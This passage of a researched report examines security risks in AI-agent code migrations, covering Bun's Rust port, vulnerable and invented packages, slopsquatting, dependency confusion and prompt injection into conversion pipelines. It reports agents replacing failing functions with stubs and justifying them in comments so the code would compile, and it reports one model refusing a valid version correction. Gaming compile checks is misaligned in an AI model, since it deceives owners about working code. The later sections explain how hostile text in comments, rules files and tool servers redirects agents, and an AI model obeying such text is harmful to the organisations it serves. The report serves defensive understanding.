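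Once all the files were in Rust, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner asked the agents to get everything to compile, and some of them replaced the functions that had errors with stubs, which have the right name but don't do the function's work, and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. This shortcut could do real harm in security code, where a stub that reports every certificate as valid would still compile.

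Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against the Rust version. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May the whole suite passed on every platform. On Debian Linux the suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks, and Sumner reports that the team skipped or deleted none of them. He then merged a change of more than a million lines.

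### Regressions that the tests missed

By July the team knew of 19 things that had worked in Zig and no longer worked in Rust, and had fixed them all. According to Sumner, most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved an assertion, a line that stops the program if something expected to be true is false. Simplified, the two versions looked like this:

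```text
Zig:   assert(graph.insertStale(file) == expected);
Rust:  debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

The line checks a result, but it also adds a file to the list that Bun uses to refresh a web page during development. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always runs the code inside the brackets. Rust's `debug_assert!` doesn't run in release builds, the versions that users install, so the code inside it doesn't run either. The developers' debug builds still worked, but release builds never added the file to the list, so page refreshing failed for some React projects.

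The consequences were minor, but if the brackets had contained a call that checked a user's permission, the released program would have skipped the check even though every test on a debug build would have passed. A reviewer comparing the two lines side by side could easily miss the mistake.

The second regression concerns a table of file names. Bun stores long file names in a main list, and when that is full it adds overflow blocks. Each block in the Zig version had room for 2,048 names. The Rust version had a placeholder of 64, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the proper value, and nobody supplied it. Sumner gives the limits as 8.4 million names before the port and 270,272 after it. Those figures fit a main list of 8,192 names and 4,095 blocks:

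- Zig: 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752
- Rust: 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272

The Zig code also contained an off-by-one error, which the agents had copied. Once the last block was full, the program tried to use entry 4,095 of a table whose entries run from 0 to 4,094. A project would have needed 8.4 million file names to trigger the error in the old version. Some real projects exceeded the new version's lower limit, and Bun crashed on them.

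In Rust, the mistake caused a panic. The team had compiled the Zig version for macOS and Linux without bounds checks, so there the same mistake would have written past the end of the table. But the port had also turned a harmless old error into one that users could reach, so a migration team can't assume that a fault that has been harmless for years will stay harmless.

Another of the 19 crashed the program on an unusual input. The old code ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text files, but the Rust function that replaced it panicked. Anyone allowed to upload a file could probably have used this to stop a server that read text this way. A fourth printed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr". The Zig code had processed colour markers in a message before inserting the name, but the Rust code inserted the name first and then looked for markers in the whole text. The extra letter did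 little harm, but the same kind of mistake causes SQL injection.

### The 13,365 unsafe blocks

A week after the merge, Bun (2026) published an AI-generated audit of the unsafe code in the port. According to the audit, about 9,300 of the 13,365 unsafe blocks could become safe code. Two thirds of the blocks came from the close translation of Zig, attempts to keep the program fast, or calls to code in other languages. One of the two most common patterns turned a read-only reference into one that can change the value. This breaks the rule against reading and changing a value at the same time, which the compiler relies on when it optimises a program.

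The audit also found unsound functions, which could corrupt memory even when called from safe code. It gave priority to repairing them, even though the repairs would not reduce the number of unsafe blocks. That order makes sense because a single unsound function can undermine any safe code that uses it, whereas an unsafe block that makes one correct call to a C library does no damage. The number of unsafe blocks mainly shows how much code someone has to check by hand.

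Miri, a checker for Rust, helps find such functions. It runs the program in an interpreter and reports undefined behaviour, but it only checks the paths that a test takes, and it can't follow most calls into C. The team now runs it on a growing part of the code. *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a summary of the code changes from 11 to 17 May, lists clean-up work on Miri and undefined behaviour, along with patches for 36 security issues that an attacker could reach. Some of these issues may have come from the Zig code.

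By July, Sumner's count was about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, barely changed since the audit. They covered about 27,000 of the 780,000 lines of Rust, or 3.5%, and 78% of the blocks were a single line long. But a large part of Bun is not written in Rust. About 20% of the program was C++ before the port, and Bun also includes large C and C++ libraries for running JavaScript, encrypting connections and storing data. The port left this code unchanged.

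After the merge, the team completed 11 rounds of review with Claude Code Security, Anthropic's tool for finding vulnerabilities, and addressed the findings. It also began continuously fuzzing all of Bun's parsers (the parts that read structured text such as CSS or YAML). The fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new part of the code. When an input causes a failure, Claude reproduces the bug and proposes a fix, which a person reviews. This led to about 15 fixes in 100 billion runs. That rate is reassuring for the parsers, but it is weak evidence about the safety of network code or permission checks.

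### Kelley's criticism

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied a day after Sumner's post with *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). The two projects had fallen out, and Kelley is openly hostile to Sumner. He concedes that the technology managed a port he hadn't thought it could. His technical objections deserve an answer despite his hostility.

In his best argument, Kelley asks why the test suite should catch mistakes in the new code when it missed those in the old. Sumner relied on the suite to show that a million new lines were good enough to merge, but it had missed all the memory errors that made him want to leave Zig. The 19 regressions suggest that Kelley's doubt is justified. In Sumner's defence, a port only needs to be as good as the program it replaces, and Rust's compiler rejects many errors that the tests don't check for.

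Kelley also calls the million lines unreviewed. Sumner says that two agents reviewed every line, and that he checked they were catching discrepancies and read a lot of the code himself beside the original. No person read all of it, and the reviewing agents used the same model that wrote the code, so they may miss the errors it made.

A third dispute is about fuzzing. Sumner writes that the team was already fuzzing Bun's runtime functions around the clock before the port, while Kelley writes that the team had told him it was fuzzing nothing. The public accounts don't settle this. It matters because Kelley claims more broadly that projects get rid of bugs by spending engineering time on them, whatever the language. Bun changed language and, within two months, also had 11 security reviews, new fuzzers and better detection of memory leaks. By July the new version had fixed 128 bugs that existed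 in the last Zig release, but it isn't known how many of them the same effort would have fixed in Zig.

Users have reported mixed results. An engineer at Prisma, a database company, told Sumner that the Rust version "perfectly" handled the memory leaks and connection failures the company had seen before. Claude Code switched to it in June, apparently with little trouble. Just before the stable release, Piirainen complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* of repeated delays and more than 5,000 open proposals for code changes. In the previous month, Bun's bot had made 15,800 commits (recorded changes), compared with Sumner's 790. At that pace, an audit of the code from May could soon be out of date.

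### After the stable release

Bun's first stable version in Rust came out on 20 August 2026. *Bun 1.4* (2026) reports more than 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3, and later updates fixed hundreds more. These totals mix security flaws with slow functions and misprinted text, so they can't show whether the port made Bun more secure, but a few individual flaws are more informative.

*Bun v1.4.1* (2026), released on 4 September, changed how Bun verifies a server's identity. When a program connects to a website, it compares the name on the server's certificate with the name it expects. Previously, Bun could take the expected name from the request's Host header instead of the web address. Some proxies copy that header from a visitor's request, so the visitor could choose which name Bun would accept. An attacker able to redirect the connection could then present a certificate for their own domain.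 The team called the old behaviour an insecure default. An older Node.js function does the same thing, so Bun may well have had this flaw before the port. The flaw is not a memory error, and the Rust compiler cannot determine which name is correct.

The next day, *Bun v1.4.2* (2026) fixed two regressions, at least one from the previous version, and two crashes related to freeing JavaScript objects. Bun traced one of the crashes to optimised code that still relied on an object after the program had freed it. The move to Rust was meant to prevent essentially this kind of error, but the JavaScript engine is written in C++.

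A more serious flaw followed in October. Web servers often compress pages in the Brotli format, and many programs contain a copy of Google's Brotli decoder, which is written in C. According to The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python and Other* (2026), specially made compressed data can make this decoder write past the end of a buffer. Bun was exposed when it fetched a compressed page from a malicious server or decompressed such data through one of its standard functions. Researchers used the flaw to run their own code on one build of Node.js, Bun's main competitor. Nobody has demonstrated this on Bun, and there are no reports of real attacks.

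The out-of-bounds write affected every version of Bun up to 1.4.3, including those written in Rust as well as Zig, and version 1.4.4 fixed it. Users who had moved to the Rust version to avoid this kind of flaw still had to install an urgent patch. A team planning a similar port should list the C and C++ libraries that the new version will still use, because any memory errors in them will remain after the migration.

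Companies have adopted the new version despite its faults. Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies' software, moved its service to Bun 1.4.4 at the end of October. Allam (2026), in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, warned customers about an unresolved regression in the HTTP/2 client and advised those who depend on it to wait. The Bun team has become more demanding about tests. When it ported Microsoft's TypeScript checker in October, the port passed all 51,210 conformance tests, but Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, wrote that these weren't enough. The team also compared the two checkers' error messages on 72 projects that it had deliberately misconfigured.

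### The flaws that remain in Rust code

Bun is a young Rust program translated from another language, so its problems might not be typical. In *rust-in-peace*, the security researcher Sergey Gordeychik (2026) used AI agents to search a wider range of Rust software for vulnerabilities, covering popular packages and several larger programs. He confirmed 63 findings, counting only those that a working attack reproduced on the real code. They included two in the Rust code that Chromium uses to process images, three in widely used software for displaying text, and six in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When he reported the results to oss-security, a public mailing list, in August 2026, maintainers had fixed or otherwise resolved 33 reports.

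Many of the flaws he describes are possible in safe Rust. Some inputs cause a panic and stop the program, as the leftover byte did in Bun. Others trigger a slow algorithm. If doubling the length of an input makes the program take four times as long, an input a thousand times longer takes a million times as long, and a single request can occupy a server for hours. He also found logic errors of the kind that affect web applications in any language.

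In Rust, a number can lose part of its value in safe code before it reaches an unsafe block. Suppose a file gives its length as 4,294,967,297 bytes, and the program converts that to a 32-bit number, whose maximum is 4,294,967,295. Rust allows this conversion, and the result is 1. The program then sets aside one byte, and an unsafe block copies the whole file into it. Because the faulty conversion is in safe code, a reviewer who reads only the unsafe blocks will see a copying routine that looks correct.

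Gordeychik doesn't give the number of findings of each type or the amount of code he searched, so his report can't show how Rust compares with C. It does show that security testing is still worthwhile after a move to Rust and is now cheap. He says testing one's own code with an agent takes a few dollars and an evening, and attackers can test it the same way.

Several of the flaws were in transitive dependencies, two or three layers below the application that an attacker would target. A fix there reaches the application's users only after every package in between has adopted it.

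## Outdated, vulnerable and invented packages

A program that moves to a new language usually needs new packages, and it inherits their flaws. A Go program can't easily use a Java library for reading spreadsheets, for example. Bun's port was unusual in keeping its large C and C++ libraries. An old COBOL program may never have used packages, because the mainframe supplied its sorting, file handling and printing. An agent migrating such a program may have to choose dozens of packages in a few days, while the developers of an ordinary program make the same choices over years and have time to notice the bad ones.

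Some of these choices arise even if the old program used only its language's standard library. Go's standard library, for example, has functions for digital signatures and for SHA-512, which computes a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Rust's has neither, so a translation needs third-party packages, which Rust programmers call crates. *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds a matching crate for each Go package and tells the model which of its functions to use. In tests on six small Go projects, most of which hash passwords or encrypt data, an average of 96% of the functions compiled and matched the original on the inputs from its unit tests. Without the look-up, no function that used a library compiled.

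The model was Claude Sonnet 3.5, from 2024, and a current agent that can read documentation and compiler errors would probably do much better. But the way the system chose crates for protecting passwords is still instructive. It collected candidates from the model's suggestions and a keyword search, then ranked them by their documentation, which shows whether a crate does the right job but not whether anyone still maintains it.

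Sometimes the target language has no suitable package. *TransLibEval* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven models translate 200 tasks that depend on outside libraries between Python, Java and C++. Accuracy was on average more than 60% lower than on tasks without libraries. Some Python libraries, such as the language-processing library spaCy, had no Java or C++ equivalent. An agent translating code that uses such a library has to combine several packages, write the function itself or guess.

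### Five problems a package can have

| Problem | Meaning | Hypothetical example in FINES |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | A newer release exists | The agent asks for version 2 of receipt-maker when version 4 is current |
| Known to be vulnerable | A public list names a flaw in this version | The town installs the font-reader release with the font-file flaw |
| Unnecessary | The program could easily do without it | The agent adds a package to check that a notice number has eight digits |
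| Malicious | Someone wrote or altered it to do harm | A receipt-maker release copies the build machine's passwords to an attacker |
| Non-existent | The registry has no package of that name | The agent asks for a PDF package that nobody has published |

These problems overlap, but a check for one can easily miss another. An outdated package may have no known vulnerabilities, and the newest release may have one that nobody has fixed. A malicious package can be up to date and missing from every vulnerability database. An invented package name is harmless at first because the installation fails, but it becomes dangerous if an attacker publishes a package under that name.

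### How often agents choose vulnerable versions

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code, from 2,807 popular GitHub projects. AI agents made 53,277 of the changes and people made the rest. Whenever a pull request added or updated a package, the researchers checked whether a public database already listed a vulnerability in that version when the pull request was submitted.

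| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions among them | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable choices for which a patched version existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable choices that needed a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that removed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect (removed minus introduced) | −98 | +1,316 |

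When the agents chose a vulnerable version of a package, a safe version was usually already available. More than a third of the agents' vulnerable choices needed a major upgrade to fix, such as from version 1 to version 2, compared with about an eighth of the humans'. A major upgrade often changes how a package works, so the program that uses it has to change too.

Singla and colleagues say they don't know whether the people and the agents were doing similar tasks, but their figures suggest that they weren't. The human pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes, compared with fewer than two for the agents. People also removed packages more often (about 37% of their changes, against 29.5%), and removing a package removes its vulnerabilities. Some of the +1,316 may therefore come from clean-up work that people did themselves. The agents' −98 is close to zero for 53,277 changes, which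 means they left the projects about as vulnerable as before.

Agents were no worse at avoiding critical vulnerabilities. The counts work out to about 0.8 per hundred packages added or updated for both groups, so the agents' extra vulnerabilities were below critical severity.

For a migration, the small percentages add up. Suppose an agent chooses 120 packages and each choice independently has the same chance *p* of being a known-vulnerable version. The chance of at least one such version is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹²⁰:

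- at the agents' rate: 1 − 0.9754¹²⁰ ≈ 95%
- at the humans' rate: 1 − 0.9836¹²⁰ ≈ 86%

On average, the agents would choose about three vulnerable versions and the humans about two, so an owner should expect to find at least one whoever chooses the packages. Real choices are not independent, because an agent that follows one rulebook may repeat the same bad choice throughout a system. This makes a system somewhat more likely to have no vulnerable versions, but a system that has any will tend to have more of them. The calculation also leaves out transitive dependencies.

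A vulnerable package version doesn't always put the program at risk. For example, the flaw in font-reader matters only if an attacker can get a font file to it. A migration also discards the old program's packages and their vulnerabilities, so it could make the program safer overall even if the new packages have a few flaws.

Singla's data can't show how many of the added packages were unnecessary. The benchmark the researchers propose would test this by giving agents some tasks that the project's existing packages can handle and others that need a new one. In one example, the program has to verify a digital signature, and a solution that uses hand-written cryptography counts as unsafe. An owner who simply tells an agent to avoid new packages may get unsafe code like this.

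### New projects add packages in bulk

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) used the same collection of pull requests and found that agents rarely add packages. Only 345 of 26,760 pull requests (1.3%) added any, and many of the additions were tools for testing and development. But those 345 added 2,128 packages, an average of about six each. Much of the variety in packages came from a few pull requests that set up whole new projects. A migration is more like these than like the small repairs that make up most of the collection.

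The two counts are hard to reconcile. Singla and colleagues classify 45% of the agents' changes as additions, or about 24,000, more than ten times as many as Twist and Zhang found. Singla's study covers seven registries and Twist and Zhang's covers four languages, but this probably explains only part of the gap. Among 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, Twist and Zhang found only nine that added packages. Small packages are very common in those languages, so their method may have missed some, which makes the 1.3% figure uncertain.

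Agents gave a version number for 75% of the packages they added, which Twist and Zhang describe as good practice. This makes builds more predictable, but if an agent recalls the number from its training data, it may request an old release when leaving the number out would have fetched the newest one.

### Versions recalled from memory

In autumn 2026, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus tested how often this happens with newer agents (*YUL*, 2026). They wrote 60 programming tasks that call for a package but don't name one, such as setting up a Python project for heavy numerical work. Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each attempted every task three times. A run counted as stale if the agent's declaration would not fetch the newest release of the package. The test excluded runs in which the agent didn't use the expected package.

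| Source of the packages | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go modules | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

GitHub Actions are ready-made steps for a build machine, such as fetching a project's code. No command installs them, so the agents typed version numbers from memory and were wrong every time. For example, they specified version 4 of one common step when version 7 was current. The totals fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek when GitHub Actions are excluded. The agents did well with Python and JavaScript because they usually ran a command that finds the newest release.

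The Maven results are the most relevant to a move from COBOL to Java. Opus looked up current versions in 24 of its 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14, which probably explains most of the difference between them. Looking up versions didn't always help. In one run, DeepSeek found that the newest release of a database connector was 26.7.0 but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

Some old versions were sensible choices. One task targeted Java 7, and both agents usually picked an old Kotlin release that still supports it. A migrated program that has to run on an old server will face similar limits. The researchers didn't measure how many of the outdated versions had known flaws. They cite a 2015 study in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues, but neglected systems may well have other faults too.

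Their system, YUL, stops an agent from recording a stale version. It uses a hook, a command that the surrounding software runs automatically at a fixed point, whatever the model decides. When the agent tries to save a manifest, YUL first looks up every listed package in the registry it comes from. It blocks the change if a package doesn't exist, if the agent has specified an old version, or if the range of acceptable versions excludes the newest. YUL then sends the agent the correct version, and the agent tries again, subject to the same checks. YUL also checks install commands that name a version.

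With YUL in place, Opus ended on the newest release in 39 of the 42 runs that had started with a stale version, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. Two of the Opus failures came from an unusual part of a Rust manifest that YUL doesn't read, and in the third, Opus deliberately chose an older version for compatibility. DeepSeek sometimes suspected that YUL's message was a prompt injection, and in its two failed runs it refused the correction. The version numbers were newer than its training data, and OpenCode presented the message as an error without giving its source. Claude Code labels such messages as coming from a hook and tells the model to treat them as the user's own words, and Opus never objected to them.

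YUL's rule assumes that the newest release is the best one, but attackers can get malicious code into new releases of genuine packages. *AgentGuard* (2026) cites event-stream, a popular package whose malicious release threatened thousands of projects that used it. Udinmwen reported in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (August 2026) that Amazon had linked a surge of such attacks to a North Korean group that poisoned trusted packages. YUL would direct an agent to a poisoned release as readily as to a sound one. Some teams wait several days before accepting any new release, but YUL would reject the slightly older version they use in the meantime. Sharma and colleagues object that waiting leaves known flaws in place for longer. Both risks are real, but their experiment doesn't measure either.

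### Slopsquatting step by step

Language models also suggest packages that don't exist, and attackers can exploit this by registering the invented names. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this in 2025, as Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui recount in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). It combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering a misspelling of a popular package's name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, describes the attack in six steps:

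1. An attacker asks a model many programming questions and collects the package names it invents.
2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one of those names. PyPI and npm don't review first-time uploads.
3. Later, a developer asks the same model, or a related one, for similar code.
4. The model suggests the invented name again.
5. The developer's package manager finds the attacker's package and installs it.
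6. The malicious code runs with whatever access the developer's machine allows.

An agent can carry out the fourth and fifth steps without anyone reading the name. If this happened on the parking office's build machine, the attacker's code could take the keys stored there.

The attack depends on models repeating the package names they invent. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) was the first large study of how often models invent packages, and it tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. In 576,000 code samples, the models invented 205,474 different names. On average, 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models and 21.7% of those mentioned by open models did not exist.

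Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. They invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. DeepSeek, the only open model, invented 4.8%, so the old gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least for DeepSeek. The best commercial models have hardly improved since the earlier study, in which GPT-4 Turbo invented 3.6%.

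These figures are from the fourth version of Churilov's paper (November 2026) and are about a fifth lower than in earlier versions. The largest correction concerns Python packages whose install name differs from the name used in code. For example, a program that uses `opencv-python` contains the line `import cv2`. Earlier versions counted many such lines as invented packages, although the code was correct. An agent can make a similar mistake, and if it tries to install the name in the code, it gets whatever somebody has registered under that name.

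All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. A single malicious package published under one of these names could therefore reach users of several companies' models. More than half of the names are one character away from the name of a real package. Registries block outsiders from registering some of them. Of the 16 JavaScript names, four are in a namespace that another organisation owns, and the security company Socket judged that anyone could register the other 12.

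Churilov's list of shared names became public by accident in April 2026, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. By November, somebody had registered one of the 104 names on the current list and 24 of 2,178 other invented names, about 1% of each group. The comparison is too small to rule out a moderate effect. At least one of the 25 packages carried malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or people keeping the names from attackers. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

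So most invented names still lead to an error message rather than an attack. But the 1% figure understates the danger, because Churilov counts a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model suggested it. A malicious package that an attacker registered in 2025 after studying older models would normally count as real.

None of the five models could consult a registry, and stronger ones have since replaced several of them, so the rates don't describe a current agent. The kind of task also matters. Hillah and colleagues found that models invented almost nothing on ordinary Python tasks that use well-known libraries. Nearly all the inventions came from prompts that asked for niche or imaginary libraries. Some of those prompts supplied the imaginary name, so they are weak evidence of how often models invent packages in normal work. But a migration could well need obscure packages,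 for instance to read the number formats and character codes of an old mainframe, and models have seen fewer examples of such packages.

### Why checking the registry is not enough

An agent that looks up every package before using it will notice when a name doesn't exist. Sharma and colleagues tested this by telling Claude Code to add a non-existent Java package without checking. The agent obeyed, and YUL blocked the change. Looking up packages is more dependable than giving the model extra documentation. Sharma and colleagues cite a study in which extra documentation reduced inventions in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and language.

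The look-up also prevents a delayed attack. If an invented name stays in a manifest that nobody has installed yet, an attacker can register it months later, and the next installation will fetch the malicious package. The look-up only helps if it is done before the attacker registers the name, because afterwards the name exists and passes the check.

A name can also belong to a real but unrelated project. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of `tabula`, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. The PDF tool is actually called `tabula-py`. The `tabula` package on PyPI arranges text into tables and was last released in 2012. Even with no attacker involved, an agent that only checks whether a package exists would add an abandoned one with the wrong function.

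In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tried to measure how often this happens with two small Llama models. Their detector flagged suggested packages as suspicious 179 times, often repeating a name, and half of the flags were for names that already existed on PyPI. Raj and Sahu describe many of these existing packages as low-quality lookalikes, but they didn't audit them. Of the roughly 90 flags on existing packages, 36 were for `pil`. Most of those are probably false alarms, because correct code imports the image package Pillow as `PIL`. The study shows that checking whether a package exists misses some bad suggestions, but probably fewer than half of them.

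One detector checks details such as whether a package links to a GitHub project. Hillah and colleagues check the package's age and whether it names an author. On 1,734 pieces of code, these checks added ten warnings about two recently registered packages, and the researchers don't know whether either is malicious. A new, legitimate package looks much like a malicious one by these measures, so they are better for choosing packages for human review than for blocking them automatically. An attacker can also fill in an author's name to make a package look legitimate.

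Wrong package names can come from documentation as well as from the model. Many websites now publish files called llms.txt to help AI agents use their products, and some of these files mention packages that nobody has registered. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, researchers found such references on 120 domains. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that when they registered a name mentioned in the documentation, an AI agent at a Fortune 500 company contacted their server within an hour. An agent can therefore install a stranger's package even when it follows official documentation.

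Agents also fetch code directly from GitHub, where a project's address includes its owner's name. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that models guessed the wrong owner for 92% of recently popular projects when given only the project's name, and that coding assistants sometimes acted on the guess.

An agent can confirm that it has the right package only with evidence from outside the registry entry, such as a link from the project's own website or a history of use by other well-known programs. Even a link needs checking, as the llms.txt cases show. Lockfiles, waiting periods and component lists help with other parts of the problem, but a lockfile doesn't check whether the package it records is the right one.

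### Private libraries and dependency confusion

Many organisations also write libraries for their own use and keep them in a private registry. Suppose the town has one called town-rates, which calculates late fees, and its newest version is 1.4. The build machine looks for packages in both the private registry and the public one. In a dependency confusion attack, someone who learns the name publishes a different town-rates on the public registry and numbers it 99.99.99. If the package manager chooses the highest version from either source, it installs the attacker's package.

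Alex Birsan demonstrated the attack in 2021. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) reports that it worked against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations, and Willison (2021) notes that Birsan earned over $130,000 in rewards for reporting it. Willison also warns Python developers that pip's `--extra-index-url` option adds a second registry, and that pip then takes the highest version it finds in either. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* describes the same problem for PHP.

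Attackers still use dependency confusion. Sonatype's *Inside a 176-Package npm Campaign Built to Beat Your Internal Dependencies* reports 176 malicious JavaScript packages, many with the version number 99.99.99. In May 2026, Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* described another group of packages named after companies' internal packages. Their code collected information about the machines that installed them.

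Unlike slopsquatting, where the model invents a package name, dependency confusion involves a correct name that the package manager fetches from the wrong place, so a more accurate model would not help. Checking that the package exists in a registry may not help either, because the attacker's package exists under the expected name. A version check like YUL's could even increase the risk if it used only the public registry, because it would recommend the attacker's version, 99.99.99.

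Package managers have settings that guard against this attack. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, npm and Microsoft's NuGet can tie specific packages to one registry, and some organisations send all requests through an internal server that chooses the source. Both defences depend on how each organisation configures its tools. A migration can easily lose such a setting because it belongs to the old package manager, not the program. An agent that moves an application from C# to Python will replace NuGet with pip. If it doesn't create an equivalent rule, the new build may look for private libraries in public registries.

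The migration may also give private libraries new names. An agent might rewrite the town's library in Python and call it town-rates-py. If nobody has reserved that name on PyPI, an attacker could register it. An agent working on an isolated machine that can't reach the private registry may then try the public one. A test would probably fail if the attacker's package lacked the right functions, but its installation code could already have run by then.

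Adding a private registry can also lead agents to install fake versions of public packages. In an experiment in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), a project's setup instructions included adding a second registry for one internal package. That registry also contained a fake, higher-numbered version of pytest, a common testing tool, and agents that followed the instructions installed it.

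## Attacks on the conversion pipeline and errors by its agents

The agents that installed the fake pytest were following a project's own setup instructions. A migration agent reads thousands of files and can act on anything it finds in them. The conversion pipeline also has more access than most employees, because it reads all the source code, installs packages, runs builds, holds credentials and proposes releases. An attacker who controls the pipeline can change the new program without finding a flaw in the old one. An agent with this much access can also do damage by mistake.

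### The parking office's pipeline

Suppose an engineer prepares the FINES migration by copying the COBOL source, the old manuals and a sample of the fines database into a repository. The agent, running on a rented machine, installs receipt-maker, translates the code and submits the result as a pull request. The build machine tests the new code, and when someone accepts the pull request, a release job uses a stored key to put the program on the town's web server.

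A trust boundary is a point where text or code from a less trusted source enters a part of the system with more access. This pipeline has four:

| Boundary | What crosses it | Who may have written it | What is on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the agent | Source code, manuals, database records, web pages | Former staff, contractors, residents, strangers | A model that can run commands |
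| Into the agent's machine | Packages and extra tools | Anyone with a registry account | All the town's source code |
| From the agent to the build machine | New code, tests and build settings | The agent | Keys and the test results |
| From the build machine to the web server | The finished program | Whoever controls the build machine | Residents' records |

These boundaries protect the town only if something enforces them. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in a job on GitHub Actions, its build service, shares one trust domain by default. An agent running there can read the job's credentials and connect to any address. If the parking office ran its agent, build and release in a single job, nothing would enforce the last two boundaries in the table.

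AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a migration agent called AWS Transform custom. According to AWS's *Workflows*, the agent runs shell commands, builds the project and can connect to outside tools. By default it reads files freely but asks before running commands. For fully automatic runs, the user adds one option that suppresses all questions and another that approves every tool. AWS warns that the second option bypasses most of the guardrails. Users can also list commands that need a person's permission, such as deleting whole folders, but AWS doesn't enforce this list in fully automatic runs, where nobody is there to answer.

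Large migrations depend on that mode. According to AWS, a user can run a transformation on three repositories at once from a laptop, or on hundreds in the cloud. The agent also draws lessons from each run and applies them to later ones unless the user turns this off. If a mistake or hostile text shaped one of those lessons, it could affect repositories that never contained the original problem. Users can read the lessons and archive the bad ones, but they have to remember to do so.

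### How hostile text reaches an agent

Prompt injection means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It resembles SQL injection, but language models have no defence as dependable as parameterised queries. The owner's request, a COBOL comment and a web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model relies on its training to distinguish instructions from other text. Better training makes the attack less likely to succeed but can't rule it out.

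Comments in legacy software are an obvious route for misleading an AI agent, but those written in 1994 predate such attacks, so recent edits deserve more suspicion. The version history will show these edits if the project has one. Recent edits to old manuals that someone has since moved to a wiki deserve the same suspicion. The sample of the fines database is a less obvious route. If residents can explain in their own words why they object to a fine, the test data includes text written by members of the public, which an agent may read while investigating a failed test.

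Other routes are open to strangers. Anyone can usually file an issue report on a public project, and an agent may read these reports to learn about known bugs. Package authors write the descriptions that an agent consults when choosing a package.

A rules file is more dangerous because the agent is supposed to obey it. It contains standing instructions, such as how to write every database query, so an attacker who can edit it doesn't need to disguise malicious instructions. Tool servers are programs that give an agent extra functions, such as searching a company's documentation, and the agent reads whatever they send back. Many of them use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan point out that MCP does not by default authenticate servers or check that a tool is unaltered. They advise teams to vet rules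 files and tool servers as carefully as they vet libraries.

Some agents also load instructions from the project they are working on. AWS's migration agent looks in the repository for "skills" (folders of instructions and scripts), and a project's skill overrides the user's own skill of the same name. This lets a team share its coding standards, but it also means an engineer migrating code from another organisation should read these folders before starting the agent.

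Suppliers have already had to fix several cases of misplaced trust. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes two coding assistants that could run certain commands on a malicious file without asking the user. Invisible characters could disguise the commands, so a person who opened the file first might not have noticed them. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw that let a project's settings run commands once the user had agreed to trust the project.

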